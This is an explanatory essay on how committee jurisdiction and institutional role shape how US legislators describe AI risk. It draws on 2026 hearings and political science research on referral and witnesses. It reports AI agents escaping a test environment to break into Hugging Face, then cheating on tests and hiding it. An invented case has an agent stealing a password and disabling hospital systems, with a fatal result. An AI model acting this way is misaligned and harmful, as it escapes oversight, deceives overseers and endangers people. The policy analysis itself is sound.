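# How committee jurisdiction and institutional role shape the way US legislators describe AI risk

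## Congressional committees, their powers over AI, and what a frame is

The US Congress does most of its detailed work on legislation in committees, which are groups of senators or representatives responsible for a fixed list of subjects. No committee in either chamber is dedicated to artificial intelligence (AI). The Armed Services committees deal with military AI, the Judiciary committees with AI in crime and copyright, the Commerce committees with AI as a commercial product, and several other committees with AI issues that affect the agencies they oversee. Several committees therefore consider the same technology, and sometimes the same event.

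One such event came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. According to Senate testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

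Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, brought up the incident on July 30 at a subcommittee hearing about telecommunications networks. The committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026) records her exchange with a witness. She went from the break-in to engineered pathogens, uranium enrichment and bomb triggers, and objected to proposals that would let AI companies certify their own models. She wanted government scientists and security agencies involved instead. She added that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation", and the Commerce Committee also handles aviation safety.

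On September 30 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on AI agent attacks for a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The main example was the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley argued that developers should be liable, saying "if you break it, you pay for it," and pitched a forthcoming bill that would make technology firms answer for attacks by their agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. Cantwell, by contrast, wanted government experts to examine a model before anything goes wrong.

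Two hearings are too few to show how much of that difference comes from the committees. The senators belong to different parties, spoke two months apart and heard different witnesses. Hawley also sits on the Judiciary Committee, which regularly deals with liability, and he may have brought the idea from there. Speakers at his hearing also raised different concerns. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did.

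One question is how much the committee where lawmakers speak, and the position they hold on it, affects which AI dangers they name and which remedies they propose. Another is whether dividing AI among so many committees leaves Congress without a coherent policy on the most serious risks.

### From introduction to the floor

Any member of Congress may introduce a bill in his or her own chamber. The chamber then sends the bill to a committee, a step called referral. House Rule X lists the subjects in each House committee's jurisdiction, meaning the matters on which it may receive and rewrite bills, and directs the House to refer bills accordingly. In practice, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan officer of the chamber, makes the referral and resolves unclear cases largely by precedent.

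Most bills stop at this point because nothing obliges the committee to act on them. If the chair takes an interest, the committee or one of its subcommittees may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses but do not change the text. The text changes at the markup, a meeting where members offer amendments and then vote on whether to report the bill, which sends it to the full chamber. Without a markup, members cannot win a committee vote on their amendments. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, and for new language in it on containing AI systems.

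A bill that passes on the floor goes to the other chamber, which can refer it to its own committees. If the two chambers pass different versions, a temporary conference committee of senators and representatives may write a compromise.

Bills usually pass a committee before a floor vote, but this is not a strict rule. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) described it as a requirement for all bills. However, party leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote, and members can attach its text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts nearly every year, such as the defense authorization. The committees that manage must-pass bills can therefore handle AI provisions on subjects outside their usual jurisdiction.

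### Authorizing, oversight and select committees

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), in the 2025–2026 Congress the House had 20 standing (permanent) committees with 104 subcommittees, and the Senate had 16 with 70. Most standing committees are authorizing committees, which write the laws that create agencies and programs, recommend how much money those should receive, and monitor how the agencies carry out the law. The Appropriations committees recommend the actual budgets.

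An authorizing committee's members therefore have a practical reason to describe a problem in terms of agencies they already supervise. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, did so on June 4, 2026, as chair of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing the cyber abilities of advanced AI and giving the government early access to new models. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Ogles reminded the room of the legal powers of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect power, water and similar systems. He then called its performance under the order "a central oversight question for this subcommittee".

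The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform may investigate almost any part of the government and a great many private companies, but its power to write law mostly covers how the government runs itself: purchasing, the civil service, and federal computer systems. Its December 2 hearing, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), returned to the agent attacks. Democrats there promised investigations and new duties for AI companies, and Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies building such models "have to be responsible for securing the systems they operate" (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). The committee can carry out the investigations itself, but a bill imposing the duties would ordinarily go to another panel, most likely Energy and Commerce.

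Either chamber can also create a select committee by passing a separate resolution. The Congressional Research Service describes select committees as a frequent choice for emerging issues that cut across the standing committees. Some may consider bills, but many may only study and investigate. The House has a select committee on competition with China, and Ogles said his committee had opened a joint investigation with it into the spread of Chinese AI models. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reported that a senator proposed one for AI in November 2026. Both Intelligence committees are formally select committees, but they are permanent and write an authorization bill every year.

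### What a chair and a ranking member control

The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a markup, and chooses most of the witnesses. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority (called the vice chair on the Senate Intelligence Committee), does not control the schedule. Both hire their own staff and make opening statements, and the minority normally picks at least one witness. Cantwell, whose party was in the minority in July, told the witness she questioned that "we invited you here because we thought you could help us".

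The ranking member's other powers depend on each committee's rules. Some rules require the chair only to consult the ranking member before acting, while others require the ranking member's agreement, according to Hudiburg's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The difference is greatest for subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chair of House Oversight need only consult, which the law firm K&L Gates considers hardly any limit in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The chair of Senate Homeland Security can also issue subpoenas alone, though this used to require the ranking member's consent.

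Hawley's hearing shows why the power to compel testimony matters. He said he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. Hawley could not compel him to appear because he chaired only a subcommittee, and that power belonged to the chair of the full committee, Rand Paul of Kentucky.

### Which committee holds which part of AI

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a guide to these committees for congressional staff. The table follows the guide for most of the agencies. The guide has no entry for House Oversight, and some of the achievements it credits to committees date from the previous Congress. It also lists Andrew Garbarino as chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, though Ogles presided over that subcommittee in June.

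| Committee | Agencies | Main statutes | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services (both chambers) | Department of Defense; nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy | Annual National Defense Authorization Act | Set rules for military AI and for AI companies that sell to the Pentagon |
| Intelligence (both chambers) | CIA, National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies | Annual Intelligence Authorization Act | Direct agencies to track foreign AI and help protect US developers from spies |
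| Judiciary (both chambers) | Justice Department, FBI, federal courts | Criminal code, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; copyright, patent and antitrust law | Create crimes and rights to sue; decide how copyright applies to AI |
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senate) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); National Science Foundation | FTC Act; Communications Act | Require testing or disclosure; protect consumers; displace state AI laws; set up federal testing bodies |
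| Energy and Commerce (House) | FTC; Departments of Energy and Commerce | FTC Act; Communications Act | Much the same, but without NIST |
| Science, Space, and Technology (House) | NIST; National Science Foundation; research at the Department of Energy | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Set up federal testing bodies; direct research and technical standards |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (Senate); Homeland Security (House) | Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Homeland Security Act; Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Defend infrastructure against AI attacks; in the Senate, also govern how agencies buy and use AI |
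| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (Senate) | Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports; financial regulators | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; Defense Production Act | Restrict exports of AI chips and models; regulate AI in finance |
| Oversight and Government Reform (House) | The whole executive branch | Laws on federal purchasing and information security | Investigate agencies and companies; govern how agencies buy and use AI |

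The House and Senate divide jurisdiction over AI differently. One Senate committee handles both the FTC, which polices deceptive products, and NIST, which houses the government's AI testing center. In the House, a bill that gave work to both agencies would fall under two committees. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate but to Foreign Affairs in the House, where Financial Services handles banks. Boundaries within a chamber are also loose. For example, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) gave one of its subcommittees jurisdiction over "technology generally".

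Each committee can act on AI companies only through the laws in its jurisdiction. A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would have the secretary of defense set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Because it is a defense measure, it would presumably not cover a developer with no Pentagon business. The House Intelligence Committee considered AI companies as targets of espionage in July, when former officials told members that US agencies had not kept up with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Only senators confirm presidential nominees, and the committee with jurisdiction over the post holds the nominee's hearing.

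Republicans chair every committee in the table until January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). K&L Gates expects Robert Garcia of California, the ranking member at House Oversight, to become its chair. Zoe Lofgren, also of California and the ranking member at House Science, is seeking to chair that committee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Senate Homeland Security's incoming chair is already preparing AI hearings, after government investigators found that the four most-used AI platforms all produced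 plans for a terrorist attack on request (CBS News, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*).

Committees' jurisdictions will probably change much less than their leaders. Congress last reorganized jurisdictions in the 1970s, according to the Brennan Center, although the House later added a Homeland Security Committee in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks.

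### What a frame is

A frame is a description of a problem that selects a harm, a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, named all four at the December 2 hearing. In his account, the harm was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the cause was human decisions, since people "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". The responsible party was whoever operated the agents, and the remedy was to hold operators to reasonable care, largely under existing laws. Someone who thinks the cause is a model too capable for anyone to contain will find that remedy weak and will want tests before release, or oppose release altogether.

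Chilson's frame and Cantwell's could both be accurate, because a frame can select among true claims as easily as among false ones. Many hearing statements are also incomplete. A senator with five minutes may describe a harm at length and never reach a remedy, and committees often differ most in the parts left out. Lawmakers' public statements are stronger evidence of how they describe a problem than of what they believe. There is also less public evidence for the Intelligence committees, which do much of their work in private.

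### Frontier risk

Frontier risk means large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. It includes cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control. The evidence for cyberattack is the most direct. At Ogles's hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google said that her company had found criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that its makers do not yet know about. On biology, Ogles described only a possibility, that a model without safeguards could help someone through the hardest steps of making a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them, who cannot reliably stop or correct them. In September, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. At the same hearing, the former OpenAI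 researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Humans would then, he said, be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on those AIs to explain what was going on. Deepfakes, biased hiring software and chatbots that harm children are also serious AI problems, but they fall outside frontier risk because much weaker models can cause them.

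## How jurisdiction changes the way a problem is described

Jurisdiction can affect how lawmakers describe an AI danger before a hearing begins, because it influences who sits on the committee, which laws the members can amend and which witnesses the chair is likely to call. After a hearing, members may write the description of the problem that emerged there into a bill, and the committee that receives that bill will probably receive similar ones later. Political scientists have studied most of these steps, though nearly all their evidence comes from older subjects such as energy, health and smoking.

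### Who sits on a committee, and which laws they can use

Members compete for committee seats, and their parties decide who gets them. In the House, each party's steering committee nominates members, the full party votes on the nominations, and the chamber approves them by resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. Political scientist David King's *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994) notes that members seek seats largely for the subjects a committee controls. A representative with a large military base in the district has reason to want Armed Services, and a former prosecutor may prefer Judiciary.

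Differences between committees are hard to interpret. If Armed Services members talk about China more than Judiciary members do, that may be because lawmakers who already worried about China asked to join Armed Services. This would be a composition effect, in which committees differ because they have different members. In a venue effect, the same lawmaker says different things depending on which committee they are speaking in.

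Scholars disagree about why Congress divides subjects among committees. On one account, members trade support so that each can bring benefits home, and a committee's view of a problem then reflects its members' local interests. On another, the chamber gives control over a subject to members who specialize in it, so the committee's view should reflect their expertise. King thought both were at work because ambition leads members to look for new subjects, and parliamentarians then send the bills to the committee with the most relevant expertise.

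House rules limit which remedies a committee can offer. The annotated *Rules of the House of Representatives* include precedents under which a committee generally may not report a bill on a subject that the House has not referred to it. The House also presumes that amendments to a law belong to the committee that produced the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. Members who want to move a bill through their own committee therefore have good reason to present a new danger as a gap in a law the committee already handles.

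Committees have more freedom in oversight than in legislation. They may review how well existing laws work, and some interpret that duty more broadly than others. Members can spend a whole hearing on a harm their committee cannot legislate on, which may be one reason so many hearing statements propose no remedy.

### How the chair chooses the title and the witnesses

A hearing's title can narrow the subject before anyone speaks. House Oversight called its December 2 hearing on agent attacks *Defend, Detect, Disclose*. All three verbs describe ways of coping with attacks rather than limits on building the agents. The effect of a title alone is difficult to measure, but researchers can count witnesses.

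*How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, has the largest count of witnesses at congressional hearings. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts them by employer into 18 types. Federal agency officials were the largest group, at 25 percent. State and local governments supplied about 11 percent, corporations 9 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent.

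Agency officials dominated the witness lists of House Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Veterans' Affairs, while business witnesses were relatively more common at Energy and Commerce, Banking, Agriculture and Small Business. Armed Services members are therefore more likely to hear about a problem from the officials who would carry out the remedy, and Energy and Commerce members from companies that would have to comply with it.

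Ban and colleagues argued that a chair's choice of witnesses depends partly on whether the committee has already committed to a bill. They compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had none, controlling for committee, issue and Congress. Committees called relatively more agency officials, researchers and corporate witnesses when there was no bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses in total and a wider range of them, with larger shares from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups. An exploratory AI hearing will therefore probably sound more technical than a hearing on an AI bill, even in the same committee.

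The researchers also counted words associated with analysis in House testimony from 1997 to 2016 to check whether different witnesses bring different information. Among witnesses, agency officials and researchers used the highest share of such words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. Officials used about 32 more of these words than citizens in an average testimony of roughly 1,900 words. The difference is modest, and word counts are a crude measure of how much a member learns.

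Staff support also matters. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science since 1972. Ban and colleagues compared the two committees that had relied on it most, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the others. Before the change, think tank and university witnesses made up about 7 percent of all witnesses. Afterward, their share in the two committees fell by at least a quarter relative to the others. Both committees now have jurisdiction over large parts of AI.

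### How witnesses affect the questions

Members often take their questions, and sometimes their bills, from what witnesses tell them. Ban, Park and You give an example from September 2023 in their book *Hearings on the Hill*. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee working on AI legislation, told witnesses that he could go down his legislative framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman" or by others who had testified.

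That remark does not show which came first, because a chair who already favors an idea can invite a witness who will recommend it. The authors stress that committees use public hearings to promote their own positions as well as to learn. They also found that testimony became less analytical as the ideological gap within a committee widened.

The age of an issue may matter too. Dye predicts in a draft paper that academics will make up a larger share of expert witnesses when an issue is new to Congress than after other groups have produced advice that lawmakers can use directly. If so, changes over several years in how a committee talks about AI could partly reflect who was available to explain it.

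### How members redescribe an issue to claim it

Jurisdiction shapes how members describe a problem, but members can also describe a problem in a way that brings it within their committee's jurisdiction. A staff director told King why they do this: "If you're not at the table, you're a nobody."

In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed a series of issues through committee hearings over the years, whereas earlier scholars had mostly compared committees at a single point in time to see whether self-selection made them biased. They found significant bias in how particular committees treated an issue, which suggests that the choice of committee matters. They also found influence in the other direction, as new committees often claimed jurisdiction when political debate redefined an issue. Tobacco is a familiar example, since agriculture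 committees could treat it as a crop and health committees could treat it as a cause of disease.

In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995) studied how committees lay claim to an issue when they have no bill. They analyzed every hearing from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and interviewed committee staff. Strict rules govern which committee may consider a bill, but chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings without one. They found that ambitious chairs used these hearings to redefine issues and encroach on other committees' subjects. Such a hearing could support a later claim to the issue or push a reluctant rival committee to act.

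Hawley promoted a liability bill at a September hearing while chairing a Homeland Security subcommittee. He also sits on Judiciary, so he may not have been trying to win the subject for Homeland Security. Knowing where he tried to send the bill would be necessary to judge his aim.

Competition for jurisdiction can change the remedy legislators propose as well as how they describe the problem. In a theoretical paper, de Figueiredo (2011) argued that members may alter their preferred policies to improve their chances of winning jurisdiction. He predicted that senior members, and young members with safe seats, will challenge other committees most often, and that the resulting policies will generally be more moderate than they would be without this competition. He examined these predictions using bills on internet intellectual property from 1999 and 2000. If he is right, an AI bill is imperfect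 evidence of the policy its sponsor would most like to see.

### How a referral becomes a precedent

King's study distinguishes two kinds of jurisdiction that guide where the parliamentarian sends a redescribed issue. Statutory jurisdiction is the list of subjects that each chamber's rules assign to a committee, usually 10 to 15. Common-law jurisdiction comes from precedent. When the parliamentarian sends a bill on an unlisted subject to a committee, later bills on that subject go there too. The House Education and Labor Committee, for example, long handled juvenile delinquency, which the rules did not mention.

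When a bill could plausibly go to several committees, the parliamentarians ask where "the weight of the bill" lies. They look for the committee whose existing work is closest to the new subject, so that the House can use expertise it already has. They can rule only when a member introduces a bill, so members have a reason to introduce bills early and draft them to resemble their committee's existing work. A loss tends to last. A former staff director told King, "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." Committees rarely take established subjects from each other through these rulings, and most of the conflict is over subjects that no committee yet holds.

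King tested the idea on the House Commerce Committee, now Energy and Commerce. He examined 2,534 hearings it held from 1947 to 1990, identified 221 topics, and judged whether the written rules covered each one. When in doubt, he assumed they did, so he probably understated the growth of common-law jurisdiction. To measure that growth, he used only hearings on bills the House had referred to the committee, because a hearing by itself sets no precedent. He measured each topic by its share of the printed pages.

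Just after Congress rewrote the rules in 1946, more than 90 percent of this activity concerned subjects on the committee's written list. In 1971, as the committee held long hearings on air pollution, solid waste, cigarette labels and car safety, 54 percent was outside the list. In 1974 the share outside the list was more than a third. By 1990 only about a third of the committee's activity was on subjects that the 1947 rules had given it.

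Over the whole period the committee gained 133 new issues, or about three a year, and 110 of them arrived in bills on subjects already in its jurisdiction. King called this path-dependent, meaning each gain depended on the ones before it. One of his examples is health. In the late eighteenth century the committee handled merchant shipping, which led it to quarantine at seaports and, in 1798, to a federal hospital service. Steamboat boilers then began to explode in large numbers, and the service put hospitals along the busy rivers. By the end of the nineteenth century the committee had broad jurisdiction over health, although the rules did not say so until 1946.

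King also found that the celebrated reforms of committee jurisdiction had changed less than they seemed to. When the House gave Commerce four subjects in 1974, including consumer protection, the committee had already gained all four through referrals. It had held hearings on food additives in 1957 and cigarette advertising in 1965, and in 1971 it received the Consumer Product Safety Act without objection. The transportation subjects it lost in 1974 had already shrunk from about a quarter of its hearing activity to less than 5 percent. Much the same was true in 1980, when the House wrote the committee's energy jurisdiction into the rules.

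Commerce gained new subjects at almost the same rate under John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired it in the 1980s and had a reputation for skill at expanding its jurisdiction, as under Oren Harris, who chaired it from 1957 to 1965 and had no such reputation. King's explanation was that a committee with a broad jurisdiction can plausibly claim almost anything new, while committees with narrow jurisdictions keep getting the same kinds of bills.

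King deliberately studied the most expansionist committee in the House, because a theory that jurisdictions never change should fail there if anywhere. His figures therefore show that jurisdictions can change a great deal, but they are a poor guide to the typical committee. The House has also moved subjects by vote since he wrote. In 1995 it abolished three committees and divided their work among others, and in 2001 it transferred securities and stock exchanges from Energy and Commerce to Financial Services. King's theory seems strongest for new subjects such as AI. There is a good case for referring an AI bill to Energy and Commerce if its sponsor presents it as a consumer protection measure, and for referring a bill on the same models to Judiciary if it amends the criminal code.

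### Why shared referral left the boundaries standing

Since 1975 the House has been able to send one bill to several committees. King argued that committees still kept their jurisdictions separate, though some scholars thought they had given up control over their own subjects in return for a share of everyone else's. By the early 1990s the House was sending 15 to 20 percent of its bills to more than one committee, nearly always by joint referral, which sent the whole bill to each committee at the same time. In practice each committee worked only on the parts within its own jurisdiction, because a committee that strayed risked a challenge on the floor.

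In the 1983–1984 Congress, the House passed about 7 percent of jointly referred bills and 17 percent of the others. The extra committees may have created more opportunities for conflict. But a parliamentarian told King that many of the jointly referred bills had no chance anyway, so giving every committee a piece did no harm.

The House abolished joint referral in 1995, according to a House guide, *House Committee Referrals*. It now names one primary committee for each bill and usually sends the bill to additional committees at the same time. Each additional committee may consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction. The Speaker can also make a sequential referral, which sends the bill to another committee, with a deadline, after the primary committee has reported it. The primary committee has an advantage because it rarely faces a deadline, while the others normally get one once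 the primary committee has finished.

House rules aim to include every committee with a claim to a bill, and a single provision can be enough to trigger a referral. If a public bill is referred to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the mistake, that committee effectively gains jurisdiction. Committees sometimes negotiate written agreements about where a boundary lies, but they do not yield easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

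Senate rules, by contrast, send a bill to the committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates", which the parliamentarian usually takes to be the subject with the most text. Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, gives forests as an example. A bill mainly about forests on state or private land goes to Agriculture, and one mainly about federal forests goes to Energy and Natural Resources, although a fire may spread from one to the other. Bills with a tax provision are an exception and go to Finance, however short the provision.

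Sending a Senate bill to two committees is rare and normally requires the consent of every senator. However, the Intelligence Committee has the right to request a bill that another committee has reported if it covers intelligence matters, and other committees have a matching right over the Intelligence Committee's bills. These rights could apply to AI bills about foreign spying.

Neither chamber's rules specify which committee has jurisdiction over AI. The House kept most of its previous rules when it adopted new ones in January 2025, and none of the committee changes described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) assigned AI to a committee. The one order on AI concerned its use in the House's own offices. For now, jurisdiction over AI in the House depends on the older subjects committees already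 cover and on the precedents each new referral sets.

### One hospital break-in, five committees

An invented case shows how these factors combine. Suppose a billing company uses an AI agent, built on a US developer's model, to collect unpaid hospital bills. The agent cannot open some of the records it needs, so it finds a staff password and uses it to get into a hospital's network. While copying files, it shuts down the system that tracks drug doses. The hospital turns ambulances away for two days, and a patient dies. The hospital also treats military families under a Pentagon contract. Investigators find that some of the agent's traffic passed through a server abroad, and they cannot yet tell whether anyone there was directing the agent.

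Five House committees could reasonably hold hearings. The table gives the description that each is best equipped to offer.

| Committee | Harm | Responsible party | Remedy it could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | An unsafe product injured patients | The developer, the billing company and perhaps the hospital | Testing and disclosure rules for developers; security standards for hospitals |
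| Judiciary | Someone committed a computer crime, and the patient's family may have no clear claim | Whoever launched the agent, and possibly the developer | A new criminal offense; a right for the family to sue |
| Homeland Security | An essential service failed | The hospital, for weak defenses, or CISA, for a late warning | Faster sharing of attack reports; more CISA help for hospitals |
| Armed Services | Military families lost care, perhaps through a hostile attack | A foreign state, or a contractor with poor security | Security conditions in defense contracts |
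| Intelligence | A foreign government may have used an American model | A foreign spy service, or the US agencies that missed it | Orders to track foreign use of AI agents and to warn developers |

All five descriptions could be partly right. Energy and Commerce has the broadest claim, since House rules give it health facilities, consumer protection and interstate commerce. Judiciary members would probably spend much of their time on intent, because federal computer crime law generally applies to people who knowingly or intentionally get into a system without permission, and here nobody may have meant the agent to do so. The Armed Services and Intelligence descriptions depend mostly on the Pentagon contract and the foreign server. If investigators found that the server was irrelevant, the Intelligence Committee would lose most of its interest, even though the agent's behavior would be the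 same.

The witnesses would probably differ too. If the pattern Ban and colleagues found held, Armed Services would hear mainly from officials, while Energy and Commerce would hear from more companies, perhaps including the developer and a hospital chain. Members of the two committees would then ask different questions about the same two days.

The agent got around a barrier without being told to, which may be the most worrying fact for frontier risk, but none of the five committees has a direct claim to that issue. Any of them could ask about it. But in the House, the federal AI testing center falls under the Science Committee, so a Homeland Security member who thought the agent's behavior was the main problem would find it easier to write a bill about warnings to hospitals.

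Suppose a member puts several of these remedies into one bill. If most of the bill dealt with product testing and hospital security, the House would probably make Energy and Commerce the primary committee and also send the bill to Judiciary and Homeland Security for their parts. The Senate would normally send the same bill to one committee, probably Judiciary if the section on crimes were the longest. But a small tax credit for hospitals that buy security software could send the whole bill to Finance. Each referral would then be a precedent for the next bill on AI agents.

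### Party, constituents and the news

Other factors could produce much of the same pattern, most obviously party. Ban and colleagues found that when the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of agency officials among witnesses at House legislative hearings fell by 2.6 percentage points, about 7.5 percent of its usual level. The share from think tanks and universities rose by 2 points, more than a fifth of its usual level. The fall in officials was concentrated in issues that the president had made a priority, which probably now include AI. If House committees call fewer officials to AI hearings once Democrats take over in January, the cause may be the election rather than a change in jurisdiction.

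One can separate the effects of party and jurisdiction by comparing members of the same party on different committees, and members of different parties on the same committee. In the hospital case, if Republicans and Democrats on Judiciary both proposed lawsuits or criminal penalties while their party colleagues on Armed Services proposed contract terms, jurisdiction would be the better explanation. If Democrats on every committee wanted binding rules for developers and Republicans on every committee did not, party would be. Party may also matter less directly than it seems. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) accept that polarization has worsened gridlock in Congress, but trace the problem to a broader cause, the capacity of committees to gather and use information.

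The influence of constituents is harder to rule out because they also affect which committees members join. A representative whose district has several large hospitals might seek a seat on Energy and Commerce, and would talk about hospitals on any committee. The most useful evidence is what one lawmaker says about the same event in two committees, because the party and the voters stay the same. Political scientists have run statistical tests of this kind on other subjects. Comparing what lawmakers say before and after they change committees is weaker evidence, because a member may move when their interests have changed.

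Lawmakers may instead be responding mostly to events. Adler and Wilkerson argue that the wish to solve problems best explains which issues Congress takes up, and AI hearings offer some support for this. Three committees discussed the Hugging Face break-in within five months of OpenAI's disclosure, and they probably would not all have chosen the subject without it. But the news explains the timing of a hearing better than it explains the remedies members propose. The best test would be to compare hearings on the same event held within a few weeks of each other. If the news were driving the descriptions, members of different committees should name similar causes and remedies. If, after allowing for party, their descriptions still differed according to the statutes their committees oversee, jurisdiction would be the more likely reason.

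Even that result would leave open whether members had adopted the committee's description or had chosen it to get the bill referred to their committee. Timing can help distinguish the two. A senator who called agent attacks a consumer problem for a year before drafting anything probably believes it, but if the description first appeared in the draft sent to the parliamentarian, the referral is the more likely motive.

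## How AI risk is described in judiciary, defense, intelligence, commerce and homeland security hearings

In September 2023, three Senate committees held hearings on AI within eight days. Democrats chaired all three and the news was the same, so differences between the hearings probably come more from the committees than from party or events. However, each chair chose the hearing's title and most of its witnesses.

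In little over a week in September, senators treated AI as a product whose makers should disclose more, as something the government buys, and as a security problem. On September 12, John Hickenlooper of Colorado chaired a Commerce subcommittee hearing called "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses were the head of one technology trade association, the head of policy at another, a dean from Carnegie Mellon University, and the director of WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit (Hendrix, 2023). Two days later, Gary Peters of Michigan held his third AI hearing in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023), on how federal agencies buy AI. On September 19, the Intelligence Committee, chaired by Mark Warner of Virginia, held a public hearing on AI's national security implications.

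### Judiciary: lawsuits, competition and state law

The Judiciary committees deal with courts, crimes and rights, and their AI hearings have often focused on who should be held responsible for an injury. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified over 15 hours on rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the experiences of AI company insiders.

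Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as industry, academia or government. Leach then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on which shared understandings of AI kept coming up. In this search, Leach drew on Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests are, and on Langdon Winner's argument that early ideas about a technology limit later choices about it.

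One of the three narratives Leach found was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the subcommittee that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses", including for cancer and climate change, without Altman's caution.

Another narrative was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. Blumenthal said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

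Leach calls the last narrative AI nationalism, the belief that American companies advance the country's values by building AI. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, warned against China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with the market-driven American one. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

Leach argues that industry supplied these narratives and senators adopted them. The evidence for that order is mixed. Blumenthal spoke after Altman, but Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Leach reports no check by a second reader and does not count how often each narrative came up or how often a senator challenged it. Because Leach set out to find industry-dominated ways of thinking, another reader might have found different themes in the same 15 hours.

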